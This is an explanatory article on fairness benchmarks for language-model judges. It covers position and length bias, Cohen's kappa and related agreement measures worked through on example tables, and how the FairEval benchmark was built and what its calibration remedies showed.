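# Fairness benchmarks for language-model judges: pairwise datasets, human labels and Cohen's kappa

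## What is a fairness benchmark for language-model judges, and why is one needed?

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to evaluate text from other models or from people. It usually receives a question and two responses, and outputs a verdict on which is better. A fairness benchmark for such judges is a collection of response pairs that people have already compared. Researchers run a judge on the same pairs to test whether its verdicts match the human ones and stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the responses.

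*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the practice, which it called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes the practice as the dominant way of evaluating language models, with hundreds of documented deployments in industry.

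### Why models came to judge other models

A short program can mark a multiple-choice exam using an answer key, but much of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. For example, one of the test questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote is a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, which has too many good responses to list in advance.

The older workaround was to have a person write one reference response and then count how many words a model's response shared with it. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts matching runs of one to four words. ROUGE, from automatic summarisation, is a family of similar scores, one of which finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Both rest on the assumption that a good response resembles the reference. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of how this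 fails in conversation. One speaker suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A model replies, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" This is a perfectly good reply, but its BLEU score is 0. The scores correlated only weakly with human ratings on Twitter conversations, and not at all on technical-support conversations. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) reports that a 2022 comparison of metrics recommended moving beyond word overlap even in translation, where BLEU comes from.

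Besides being noisy, overlap scores can consistently favour one kind of model. *BALSAM*, a benchmark for Arabic (Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues, 2025), first ranked 22 models by BLEU and ROUGE. SILMA-9B, a fairly small model, came first, but it came 18th when three people rated a sample of the responses. It had scored well on overlap because its answers were terse. When the answer to a question was Paris, SILMA-9B gave only the name, as the reference did, while other models wrote 25 words or more around it. Averaged over the types of task, the correlation with human ratings was 0.13 for BLEU and 0.11 for ROUGE, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The organisers dropped both scores and adopted a model judge.

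Word overlap works on some questions. *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge, reports correlations above 0.85 between overlap scores and human ratings of whole systems on its text questions. This is probably because so many of the answers are names, but such questions come close to having an answer key.

The obvious alternative is to ask people, since the scores were meant to approximate their opinion, but this takes many ratings. In BALSAM, having three raters score 22 models on 254 questions, a small sample of the full test set, took 16,764 ratings, and each further model would add 762. Comparing models in pairs takes even more work, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Twenty-two models form 231 pairs, so a full round on 254 questions would take 58,674 comparisons, even with one rater per comparison. A language-model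 judge makes that many comparisons practical. It can also give a short explanation with each verdict, which BLEU cannot.

### One item, and the prompt around it

Each item in a benchmark of this kind consists of a question, two responses and a human label. The item below comes from LLMBar. Zeng, Yu and colleagues introduced this benchmark in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), and researchers still use it, for example in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026).

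| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | "Can you provide a syntactic inversion of the following sentence?" The sentence is: "The trees were covered with snow." |
| Response 1 | "The trees were not covered with snow." |
| Response 2 | "Covered with snow were the trees." |
| Human label | Response 2 is better. |

The label is hard to dispute because a syntactic inversion changes the word order and keeps the meaning, while Response 1 reverses the meaning without changing the order. The judge receives every row of the table except the last.

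It sees them inside a prompt. In a shortened paraphrase, the standard prompt of Zheng and colleagues runs like this:

> Act as an impartial judge of two AI assistants. Decide which follows the instructions and answers the question better. Consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Ignore the order of the responses, their length and the assistants' names. Compare the two in a few sentences, then answer A, B, or C for a tie.

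The question comes next, followed by the two responses, labeled Assistant A and Assistant B. These two positions are called slots, and whoever runs the test decides which response goes in each.

This arrangement is called pairwise comparison, because the judge sees one question with two responses and decides which response is better. Prompts vary, and the plainest one used by Zeng and colleagues instructs the judge not to explain its choice or declare a tie. Judges can also grade a single response on a scale, which takes less work when there are many models to rank. Zheng and colleagues warn that single grades may miss subtle differences between two responses and are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

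To compare two particular models, researchers usually restate each verdict from the point of view of one of them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, did this for Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, and ChatGPT when they built FairEval, an early benchmark of this kind. A "win" means that the chosen model's response is better, "lose" means that the other model's response is better, and "tie" means that neither is. These labels refer to the models, not to the slots their responses appear in. If Vicuna's response is in the first slot and the judge outputs "first", Vicuna wins. If the two responses then trade places and the judge outputs "first" again, Vicuna loses, so the two verdicts contradict each other even though the output is the same.

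### What "fair" means here

Wang and colleagues called judges unfair because changing only the order of the two responses could change their verdicts. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses fairness more broadly to mean resistance to any cue unrelated to content, such as position, length, format or the model that wrote the response. More generally, a judge is fair to the extent that its verdict depends only on the quality of the two responses under the criteria in the prompt.

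Four irrelevant features come up again and again:

- Slot: GPT-4 compared two responses about business etiquette in Japan and picked whichever came first, both times on the ground that it was more detailed. A tendency of this sort is position bias.
- Length: a response explains in a two-point list how cells turn DNA into proteins, a second version adds the same two points in other words, and the judge picks the padded version.
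- Style: a student asks for a science project, and a polished, neatly formatted plan for a time machine beats a plan for an alternative to plastic bottles.
- Authorship: a judge compares a response that it wrote itself with one from another model, and picks its own although people find the other better.

Zheng and colleagues observed the first two examples in real judges. The third adapts an LLMBar item, and the fourth is hypothetical. Authorship is the hardest of the four to study. Swapping two responses or padding a list is easy, but rewriting a response in another model's style without changing its quality is difficult, as Zheng and colleagues point out. Without that step, it is hard to tell whether a judge favors its own responses because it wrote them or because they are good.

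Telling the judge to ignore such things does not reliably stop them from affecting its verdicts. Wang and colleagues tested a prompt that included an instruction to disregard the order of the responses, and verdicts still changed with the order.

What counts as irrelevant is also partly debatable. The prompt paraphrased above treats level of detail as a merit and length as a distraction, but detailed responses are usually long. Style can also be a legitimate criterion. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, has one pairwise comparison for analytical quality and another for professional presentation, which includes polish. Slot is clearly irrelevant, because no sensible criterion makes a response better for coming first.

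In writing about AI, "fairness" more often means fairness between social groups, which is not the sense used here. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), for example, studies fairness in that sense by examining whether models produce stereotypes about groups of people. A judge could treat both slots equally and still miss a stereotype in either response, or detect stereotypes reliably and still favour the first slot.

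### Two separate tests

Researchers check whether a judge matches people by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Several people often label the same item, and the verdict most of them gave, called the majority label, then serves as the reference. The simplest measure is the share of items on which the judge and the label match. Many studies add Cohen's kappa, which corrects that share for matches expected by chance. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) criticizes many existing benchmarks for taking their labels from judge models or scripts, with no person checking them. If the model that supplied the labels is biased, the labels reflect that bias, and a new judge with the same bias scores well.

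The other test is whether a verdict stays the same after a change that should not affect it. The usual method is to have the model judge every pair twice, swapping the order of the responses, and count how often the preferred response changes. This requires no human labels, so it is easy to repeat on new material.

A judge can pass the swap test and still disagree with people. For example, a judge that always picks the longer response has a perfect record on the swap test, because swapping the slots never changes its verdict. One LLMBar item asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. One response states in five words that there was an independence referendum, and the other is a long paragraph on the region's culture, economy and politics that never answers the question. This judge would pick the paragraph in either order and be wrong both times. A judge can also agree with people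 on most items, because one response is plainly better in most of them, and still let the slot decide the close ones. Close items are the ones that matter when two models are nearly equal. Norman and colleagues therefore take separate measurements of agreement with people, bias, and whether a judge repeats its own verdicts.

### What depends on the judge

*JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark of difficult response pairs, argues that people increasingly use judges to assess, compare and improve models but do little to check whether the judges themselves are reliable. Three of these uses show what an unfair judge could affect.

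Ranking models is the most visible use of language-model judges. GDPval-AA v2.1, for example, tests models on real work tasks from 44 occupations and rates them through blind pairwise comparisons, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, so a model gains points by beating others and gains more for beating a strong one. A panel of judges makes the comparisons, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*; in the first version the judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Some irrelevant features threaten such a ranking more than others. If each model's responses appear first half the time, position bias largely averages out over many comparisons. A preference for length does not, because it favors the wordier model in every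 comparison. Remeli and Hardt (2026) offer some reassurance in *Correct Looks Better*, where they found that rankings from pairwise comparisons strongly agree with rankings by accuracy. However, they could check this only where correct answers exist, and judges came into use largely for questions that have none.

Yang and colleagues list preference learning among the current uses of judges. In this method, developers train a model on pairs of responses, one marked as preferred, so that the model becomes more likely to produce responses of that kind. If a judge does the marking and favours long responses, the training rewards length. Bias in a judge can therefore change the model being trained, as well as mislead people who read the judge's rankings.

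Safety evaluations are the third use, and *Redirected, Not Removed* is a recent example. In three of its seven tasks, GPT-5.4-mini read other models' responses and recorded whether each contained a stereotype. It labelled responses one at a time, so a response's position in a pair could not affect its label. The labels still had to be checked against human labels, because the model under test looks safer than it is if the judge overlooks stereotypes. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 150 of the responses, independently of each other, and compared their labels with the judge's.

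## What does Cohen's kappa measure, and why not simply count matches?

Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters give the same label, beyond the matches expected by chance. Raw agreement, the share of items on which the labels match, is easier to calculate and explain, but a judge can score well on it without reading either response.

A made-up benchmark of 100 items shows how both numbers work. Each item compares a response from model A, always in the first slot, with a response from model B, always in the second. (A real benchmark would vary the slots.) The possible labels are A, tie and B. The rows below give the human annotators' majority label, and the columns give the judge's verdict.

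| | Judge: A | Judge: tie | Judge: B | Human total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: A | 32 | 3 | 10 | 45 |
| Human: tie | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Human: B | 11 | 2 | 32 | 45 |
| Judge total | 48 | 6 | 46 | 100 |

The matches lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right: 32 + 1 + 32 = 65. Raw agreement is therefore 0.65.

### What a count of matches misses

Suppose another judge answers A on every item, which is the most extreme form of position bias. It matches people on the 45 items where they preferred A. If model A were stronger and people preferred it on 70 items, the same judge would have a raw agreement of 0.70. That is higher than the 0.65 of the judge in the table, whose verdicts depend at least partly on the responses.

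The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives a similar example from medicine, with artificial data. One observer answers "yes" for 20 subjects and "no" for 80. A second observer also answers "yes" for 20, and matches the first on 80 of the 100 subjects. A third observer answers "no" every time and also matches the first on 80. The second and third observers therefore have the same raw agreement with the first.

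Raw agreement also depends on the number of labels. A judge that picks each label with equal probability matches people on about half the items if ties are not allowed and about a third if they are, so a raw agreement of 0.65 is less impressive on a benchmark without ties. In their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio argue that raw agreement is not comparable across studies, both for this reason and because some labels are more common than others.

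### Deriving kappa

Cohen (1960) introduced kappa in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* to measure agreement between two raters. According to *Interrater reliability* (McHugh, 2012), Cohen was concerned that unsure raters may guess and that some of their guesses will match. Kappa therefore compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree by chance.

To find the second number, imagine two people who label the 100 items without looking at them. One uses each label as often as the human annotators did: A for 45% of items, tie for 10% and B for 45%. The other uses each label as often as the judge did: 48%, 6% and 46%. These percentages are the label shares. Since neither person looks at the items, the two sets of labels are independent, and the probability that both people give a particular label is the product of its two shares:

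- both A: 0.45 × 0.48 = 0.216
- both tie: 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.006
- both B: 0.45 × 0.46 = 0.207

The sum, 0.429, is the chance agreement. If h_k is the share of items to which people give label k, and j_k is the judge's share for the same label, the general formula is:

> p_e = Σ h_k × j_k, summed over all labels k

Perfect agreement is 1, so the most that any judge could achieve beyond chance is 1 − p_e, or 0.571. The judge in the table achieved p_o − p_e, where p_o is raw agreement: 0.65 − 0.429 = 0.221. Kappa is the second quantity divided by the first:

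> κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = 0.221 / 0.571 = 0.39

In other words, the judge achieved 39% of the agreement available beyond chance. The division makes perfect agreement equal 1 on every benchmark, however high chance agreement is.

Artstein and Poesio describe an old objection to the simpler assumption that chance gives every label the same probability: anyone can raise the score by adding labels that nobody uses. With three labels, chance agreement is one third and the judge in the table scores 0.475. Adding a fourth option, "both responses are unusable", which neither the annotators nor the judge ever choose, lowers chance agreement to a quarter and raises the score to 0.53, although no verdict has changed. Kappa stays at 0.39 because an unused label has a share of zero and adds nothing to its estimate of chance agreement.

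A chance agreement of 0.429 is the rate at which two imaginary raters would be expected to match if they guessed on every item. It does not mean that the judge guessed on 43 items, or on any. Because real raters seldom guess on every item, McHugh argues that kappa may lower the estimate of agreement too far, and advises researchers to report raw agreement as well. The advice is sound even if one rejects the objection, since raw agreement measures how often the raters match, while kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds the chance level.

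*Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review of the statistics of clinical testing, lists three assumptions behind kappa: the items are independent of each other, the labels are mutually exclusive, and the raters work independently. Pairwise verdicts are mutually exclusive, because a response cannot both win and tie. But items that share a question are not fully independent, and annotators who see the judge's verdict before giving their own are not independent of the judge.

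### One, zero and below zero

A kappa of 1 means the two raters matched on every item, and 0 means they matched exactly as often as would be expected by chance from their label shares. The judge that always answers A gets 0. Its share for A is 1, so chance agreement is 0.45 × 1 = 0.45, the same as its raw agreement. If people prefer A on 70 items, both numbers rise to 0.70 and kappa is still 0. Any judge that gives only one label also gets 0, unless people give only that label too, in which case kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

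In the University of York example, the observer who always answers "no" also has a kappa of 0, while the observer who has just as many matches but distinguishes between subjects has a kappa of 0.375. Another observer in the guide gives 20 "yes" and 80 "no" answers that are unrelated to the first observer's. These two match on 68 of 100 subjects, but their kappa is 0, so kappa detects random answers as well as constant ones.

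A negative kappa means that the raters matched less often than they would by chance. For a judge, a clearly negative kappa is a good reason to look for a bug. If a script swapped A and B in the judge's output, the matches in the table would drop from 65 to 22, chance agreement would stay at 0.429, and kappa would be −0.37. When two raters never match, kappa equals −p_e / (1 − p_e), or −0.75 with the label shares in the table. It reaches −1 only if the raters use just two labels, each half the time, and never match.

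Kappa treats the two raters alike. Swapping the rows and columns of the table would leave it at 0.39, because the formula does not assume that the human labels are correct. This suits the situations Cohen was writing about, in which "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments" (quoted by McHugh). But it also means that kappa, like raw agreement, cannot detect an error that both raters make.

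### Weighted kappa: a tie is a smaller mistake than a reversal

So far, every mismatch has counted the same, even though win, tie and lose have an order, with tie in the middle. When people prefer A, it is worse for the judge to pick B than to declare a tie, because a tie misses a difference while B is the response people rejected. Of the 35 mismatches in the table, 14 involve a tie and 21 reverse the human preference.

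Cohen proposed weighted kappa in 1968 to treat some disagreements as more serious than others. Researchers give each pair of labels a weight, which is larger for more serious disagreements. The most common choice, linear weights, makes the weight proportional to the number of steps between the labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, a match has weight 0, confusing A or B with a tie has weight 0.5, and confusing A with B has weight 1.

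The calculation compares two amounts of disagreement. The observed amount is the weighted share of mismatches:

> D_o = (14 × 0.5 + 21 × 1) / 100 = 0.28

The expected amount again comes from the label shares. By chance, one rater would say A and the other B on 0.45 × 0.46 + 0.45 × 0.48 = 0.423 of the items. Exactly one of them would declare a tie on 0.45 × 0.06 + 0.10 × 0.48 + 0.10 × 0.46 + 0.45 × 0.06 = 0.148 of the items. With the weights, this gives:

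> D_e = 0.423 × 1 + 0.148 × 0.5 = 0.497
>
> κ_w = 1 − D_o / D_e = 1 − 0.28 / 0.497 = 0.44

If every mismatch had weight 1, the same formula would give 1 − 0.35 / 0.571 = 0.39, which is ordinary kappa. The weighted value is higher because the judge's mismatches are milder than those expected by chance, since 40% of them involve a tie, compared with 26%.

The result depends on the weights, which the data don't determine. Quadratic weights, proportional to the square of the number of steps, would reduce the weight of a confusion with a tie to 0.25 and raise the score to 0.47. The effect is greater when there are more labels. In data cited by the University of York guide, a general practitioner and a health visitor each rated the health of 366 patients as poor, fair, good or excellent. Kappa was 0.13 without weights, 0.23 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights. The guide therefore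 advises researchers to choose the weights before they see the data and to state which they used. Cohen wanted a committee of experts to set the weights, but according to the guide, most people probably use their software's default.

### Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

*Beyond kappa*, a review by Banerjee and colleagues (1999), describes many extensions of Cohen's measure. The three below are often used in studies of judges, where more than one of them is sometimes called simply "kappa". Their values hardly differ on the 100 items.

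| Measure | Difference from Cohen's kappa | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | – | 0.387 |
| Scott's pi | Pools the two raters' label shares | 0.386 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Pools label shares and allows many raters | 0.386 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pools label shares, allows many raters, missing labels and any scale | 0.389 |

Scott's pi (1955) predates kappa and assumes that both raters have the same chance of choosing each label. It therefore averages their label shares, then squares and adds the averages to calculate chance agreement. In the table, the average share of A is 0.465, halfway between the annotators' 0.45 and the judge's 0.48. The choice between pi and kappa matters more when a judge strongly favours one label. Suppose a different judge also matches people on 65 items, but answers A 70 times, tie 6 times and B 24 times. Its kappa is still 0.39, because people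 chose A and B equally often and chance agreement has not changed. Its pi drops to 0.36.

Some statisticians object that kappa rewards raters for using labels differently. Artstein and Poesio defend it with the example of an investor who consults an optimist inclined to say "buy" and a pessimist inclined to say "sell". The two will agree less often than two neutral analysts, but when they do agree, their advice deserves more trust. Artstein and Poesio recommend pi or alpha for testing whether other annotators would reproduce a set of labels, because individual annotators' habits make labels harder to reproduce. Kappa measures agreement between two particular raters, so it suits comparing one judge with one set of reference labels. Its insensitivity to the lopsided judge is still a reason to report how often the judge uses each label.

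Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, is for more than two raters, so researchers often use it to measure how well human annotators agree among themselves. Each item's score is the share of rater pairs that agree. If two of three annotators choose A and the third declares a tie, only one of the three pairs agrees, and the item scores 0.33. The average score over all items replaces raw agreement, and chance agreement is calculated from each label's share of all the raters' labels combined. In one study that the University of York guide reports, ten analysts watched recorded family discussions and classified 40 statements as typical of an adult, a parent or a child. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.43. Artstein and Poesio point out that the name is confusing, because the measure extends Scott's pi and equals it when there are two raters.

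Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures. Like weighted kappa, it is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and researchers choose how far apart any two labels are. It therefore works for unordered labels, for ordered ones such as win, tie and lose, and for numerical grades. It also allows for missing labels, so it is useful when many annotators each label only part of a benchmark. Alpha is slightly above pi in the table because it includes a small correction for sample size. With the half-step weight for ties, alpha on the 100 items is 0.44, the same as weighted kappa to two decimals. Artstein and Poesio warn that different distances give different values of alpha for the same labels, which makes any single value harder to interpret.

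### Why a correlation is not agreement

A correlation shows whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, while agreement requires them to be the same. Suppose that people prefer A on 50 items and declare a tie on the other 50, while a judge declares a tie on the first 50 and prefers B on the rest. If A is coded as 1, a tie as 0 and B as −1, the judge's number is always one lower than the human one, so the correlation is 1. But the judge doesn't match people on any item, and kappa is −0.33. The judge would also rank model B above model A, the reverse of the human ranking.

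The judge in this example has a systematic error, a constant bias against model A. *Reliability and measurement error*, a textbook chapter, calls correlation coefficients useless for assessing such errors. They are more appropriate when two measures use different scales. BALSAM's organisers, for instance, could not have counted matches between BLEU scores and human ratings, because the two use different units. When labels share a scale, correlation can be high even though agreement is poor, and studies that report only a correlation do not show which labels the judge gets wrong.

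### From numbers to words

Papers often describe a kappa value with a word such as "moderate" or "substantial". Most of these words come from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). McHugh later proposed a stricter scale for health research.

| Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|
| Below 0: poor | 0.20 or less: none |
| 0.00–0.20: slight | 0.21–0.39: minimal |
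| 0.21–0.40: fair | 0.40–0.59: weak |
| 0.41–0.60: moderate | 0.60–0.79: moderate |
| 0.61–0.80: substantial | 0.80–0.90: strong |
| 0.81–1.00: almost perfect | Above 0.90: almost perfect |

Landis and Koch devised their labels for kappa values to discuss one set of data. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had read the same patient records and sorted them into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients. Cohen's kappa is 0.21 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.30 for the New Orleans patients, both "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale. Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for that example, but the scale became a general standard. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a systematic review,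 found that most of the studies it covered used the scale to interpret kappa.

McHugh objects that the older scale, which *Interrater reliability* credits to Cohen, is too generous. On that scale, a kappa of 0.61 counts as "substantial", but McHugh argues that 61% agreement would mean almost 40% of the data are faulty, which no clinical laboratory could accept. The worry about low standards is reasonable, but McHugh treats kappa as raw agreement here. With the chance agreement of the 100-item example, a kappa of 0.61 corresponds to a raw agreement of 0.78. McHugh does acknowledge that kappa is usually lower than raw agreement, and gives an example in which raw agreement is 0.94 and kappa is 0.85.

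Research on language has a third convention. In 1996 Jean Carletta urged computational linguists to adopt kappa from content analysis, a field in which trained readers classify texts. Kappa came with a rule from Klaus Krippendorff, the creator of alpha, that values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff had offered the 0.67 limit very cautiously and later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

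The judge in the example, with its kappa of 0.39, is therefore "fair" according to Landis and Koch, "minimal" according to McHugh, and too unreliable for even tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule. Kappa can rise without the judge getting any better. Linear weights raise it to 0.44, which is "moderate" for Landis and Koch and "weak" for McHugh, and leaving out the 15 items on which either side declared a tie raises it to 0.51.

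The number of labels can also move a score across a boundary. Suppose two raters each label 85% of items correctly and make their mistakes independently, all labels are equally common, and the mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong labels. Their kappa is 0.49 with two labels and 0.60 with three, so on McHugh's scale the same accuracy gives "weak" agreement with two labels and "moderate" agreement with three. Kappa also depends on how common each label is, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing values across studies.

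How much agreement is enough also depends on what the labels are for, according to the University of York guide. Mistakes matter less in a judge that helps a developer choose between two drafts of a prompt than in one that decides whether a model is safe to release. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". It is more useful to compare a judge's kappa with the kappa between people on the same items, calculated with the same labels and weights.

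## How was the FairEval benchmark built, and what did it find?

FairEval consists of 80 questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT, one from Vicuna-13B, and a human label of win, tie or lose. Wang and colleagues built it in May 2023 to test GPT-4 and ChatGPT as judges. When they swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 changed its verdict on almost half of the items and ChatGPT on more than four fifths. They then used the human labels to test three remedies.

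### Eighty questions and two chatbots

The questions date from the launch of Vicuna two months earlier. The Vicuna Team (2023), a group of researchers from several universities, had trained the chatbot on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users shared online, and wanted a quick way to compare it with other chatbots. They chose eight question categories, such as roleplay, coding and math, and Fermi problems (rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up). GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the team kept ten per category.

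GPT-4 also judged the answers, scoring each from 1 to 10. Vicuna's total was 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693. When the team announced Vicuna, they said it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote. They had also noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and math.

To check the judge, Wang and colleagues kept the 80 questions and the answers from Vicuna and ChatGPT. Three of the researchers labelled every pair, and the majority label became the reference. They assessed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, the four criteria in the Vicuna Team's prompt for GPT-4. They saw the answers in random order, so a preference for one position would not consistently help either model.

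Each annotator spent about three minutes per item, or four hours on the whole set. Wang and colleagues put the cost at $30 per annotator, or $7.50 an hour. In an earlier version of the paper, they described three groups of annotators paid $15 an hour, for a total of $180. They also released the code, the answers and the human labels, so other researchers could reuse the items without paying for new annotation.

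### Swapping the answers

The Vicuna Team's prompt asks the judge to write two scores on the first line and an explanation below them. The answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores make a tie. Wang and colleagues ran this prompt twice on each item, with the answers in opposite slots, and calculated the conflict rate:

> conflict rate = number of items whose verdict changes after the swap / number of items

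Each verdict here is a win, tie or loss for Vicuna. The researchers repeated the test with Vicuna and Alpaca-13B, a weaker open chatbot.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna wins when shown first | Vicuna wins when shown second | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% (37 of 80) |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% (4 of 80) |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% (66 of 80) |
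| ChatGPT | Alpaca | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% (42 of 80) |

When ChatGPT judged Vicuna's answers against its own, it strongly favoured whichever answer came second. Vicuna won 2 of the 80 comparisons when its answer came first and 66 when it came second, so anyone could have made either model win by choosing the order. As a judge, GPT-4 favoured the first answer, but less strongly.

The conflict rate counts every change equally, whether a win becomes a loss or only a tie, and it doesn't show which slot the judge prefers. The win rates in each order show that preference but can hide conflicts. Against Alpaca, GPT-4 gave Vicuna 74 wins in each order, yet four of its verdicts changed when the order was switched.

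Wang and colleagues concluded that stronger models suffer less from position bias, but their results with another prompt complicate this. When they asked for a direct choice between the answers, without scores, GPT-4's conflict rate on the Vicuna–ChatGPT pair rose to 57.5%, while ChatGPT's fell to 43.8% (50.0% in a later version of the paper). ChatGPT also switched to favoring the first answer, with Vicuna winning 67.5% of comparisons when it came first and 45.8% when it came second. Both the size and the direction of the bias therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, and a conflict rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

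### Why close pairs expose position bias

GPT-4's conflict rate was nine times higher when it compared Vicuna with ChatGPT than when it compared Vicuna with Alpaca, although the prompt and questions were the same. This is probably because Vicuna and ChatGPT were closer in quality.

Suppose a judge adds one point to whichever answer comes first. Without this bonus, it would give Vicuna 8, ChatGPT 8.5 and Alpaca 6.

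| Comparison | Vicuna first | Vicuna second |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna and ChatGPT | 9 to 8.5: win | 8 to 9.5: lose |
| Vicuna and Alpaca | 9 to 6: win | 8 to 7: win |

The bonus is the same in both rows, but it reverses the verdict only in the first. In general, if the gap between the answers is g and the bonus is b, the judged gap is g + b in one order and g − b in the other. The verdict is the same in both orders only if g is larger than b.

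The Vicuna Team's scores fit this explanation. On average, GPT-4 scored ChatGPT 0.7 points per question above Vicuna, and Vicuna 1.5 points above Alpaca. Wang and colleagues also grouped their items by score gap and found that response order strongly affected GPT-4's verdicts when the gap was at most one point, while verdicts were fairly stable when it was more than two. This second check is slightly circular, because the gap comes from the same judge and a small gap takes only a small change to reverse. But its result agrees with the Alpaca comparison, where the models clearly differ in quality.

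A low conflict rate may therefore mean only that the pairs were easy. If Wang and colleagues had tested GPT-4 only on Vicuna against Alpaca, they would have found a 5% conflict rate and little reason to worry. ChatGPT's 52.5% on the same pair is worse than it looks, because its slot preference often outweighed a large difference in quality.

### Explaining before scoring

Each part of a language model's output depends only on the text before it. With the Vicuna Team's prompt, the judge gives its scores before its explanation, so the explanation can't influence the scores and may only justify a choice the judge has already made.

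Wang and colleagues reversed the order, so that the judge wrote an explanation, which they call evidence, before giving the scores. They had the judge do this three times per item and averaged the scores. To get different explanations, they raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 1. They named the procedure multiple evidence calibration.

For ChatGPT, almost all of the benefit came from putting the explanation before the scores. Doing this once raised its raw agreement with the majority label from 44.4% to 52.6%, and averaging the scores from three explanations added only 0.6 points. Agreement levelled off or fell slightly with five and seven. The procedure also cut ChatGPT's conflict rate from 82.5% to 35.0%, even though each verdict still came from showing the answers in a single order. With the direct-choice prompt, the conflict rate fell much less,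 from 50.0% to 42.5%.

### Averaging over both orders

In balanced position calibration, the judge scores each item in both orders, and each answer's final score is the average of its two scores. In the invented example above, Vicuna gets 9 in the first slot and 8 in the second, for an average of 8.5. ChatGPT gets 8.5 and 9.5, for an average of 9. ChatGPT leads by half a point, as it did without the bonus, because each answer receives the bonus once.

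The bias cancels completely only if the bonus is the same for both answers. If a judge gives long answers a larger bonus for being in the first slot, for example, some of the bias remains.

With three explanations per order, this procedure requires six outputs per item instead of one. The table shows how closely each version of the judges matched the majority labels.

| Procedure | GPT-4: raw agreement | GPT-4: kappa | ChatGPT: raw agreement | ChatGPT: kappa |
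|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, then explanation | 52.7% | 0.24 | 44.4% | 0.06 |
| One explanation, then scores | 56.5% | 0.29 | 52.6% | 0.23 |
| Average of three explanations | 58.7% | 0.30 | 53.2% | 0.24 |
| Three explanations in each order | 62.5% | 0.37 | 58.7% | 0.31 |

ChatGPT's original verdicts matched the human ones 44.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.06. That kappa implies a chance agreement of about 41%, so picking verdicts at random in the same proportions as ChatGPT would be expected to match the human verdicts almost as often.

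With both remedies, ChatGPT matched people more often than GPT-4 did with the original prompt, so how the researchers ran the judge mattered at least as much here as the choice of model. The remedies also helped with the direct-choice prompt, where ChatGPT's agreement with people rose from 50.2% to 60.3% and its kappa from 0.18 to 0.35. The gap in agreement between the two prompts shrank from almost six percentage points to less than two.

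Wang and colleagues give no conflict rate for the last row. The procedure already includes both orders, so swapping them yields the same six outputs, and the rate would be zero for any judge, however biased. Agreement with people is more informative here, and even the improved GPT-4 disagreed with the majority label on 30 of the 80 items.

### Sending divided verdicts to people

The third remedy, human-in-the-loop calibration, gives people the items on which the judge contradicts itself most. Each item already has six outputs, three in each order, and each output's scores imply a verdict. Wang and colleagues measure how mixed the six verdicts are with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

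> H = −Σ p_k × log₂ p_k, summed over win, tie and lose

Here p_k is the share of the six verdicts that have label k. A label that never occurs adds nothing. (The base of the logarithm changes the units but not the ranking of the items.)

Suppose the judge's verdicts on Vicuna are win, win and tie when Vicuna comes first, and win, lose and lose when it comes second. That makes three wins, one tie and two losses:

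- win: 1/2 × log₂ 2 = 0.500
- tie: 1/6 × log₂ 6 = 0.431
- lose: 1/3 × log₂ 3 = 0.528

The entropy is 1.459, close to the maximum of 1.585, which occurs when there are two verdicts of each kind. Five wins and a loss would give 0.650, and six wins would give 0. The example would therefore be near the top of the list for human review.

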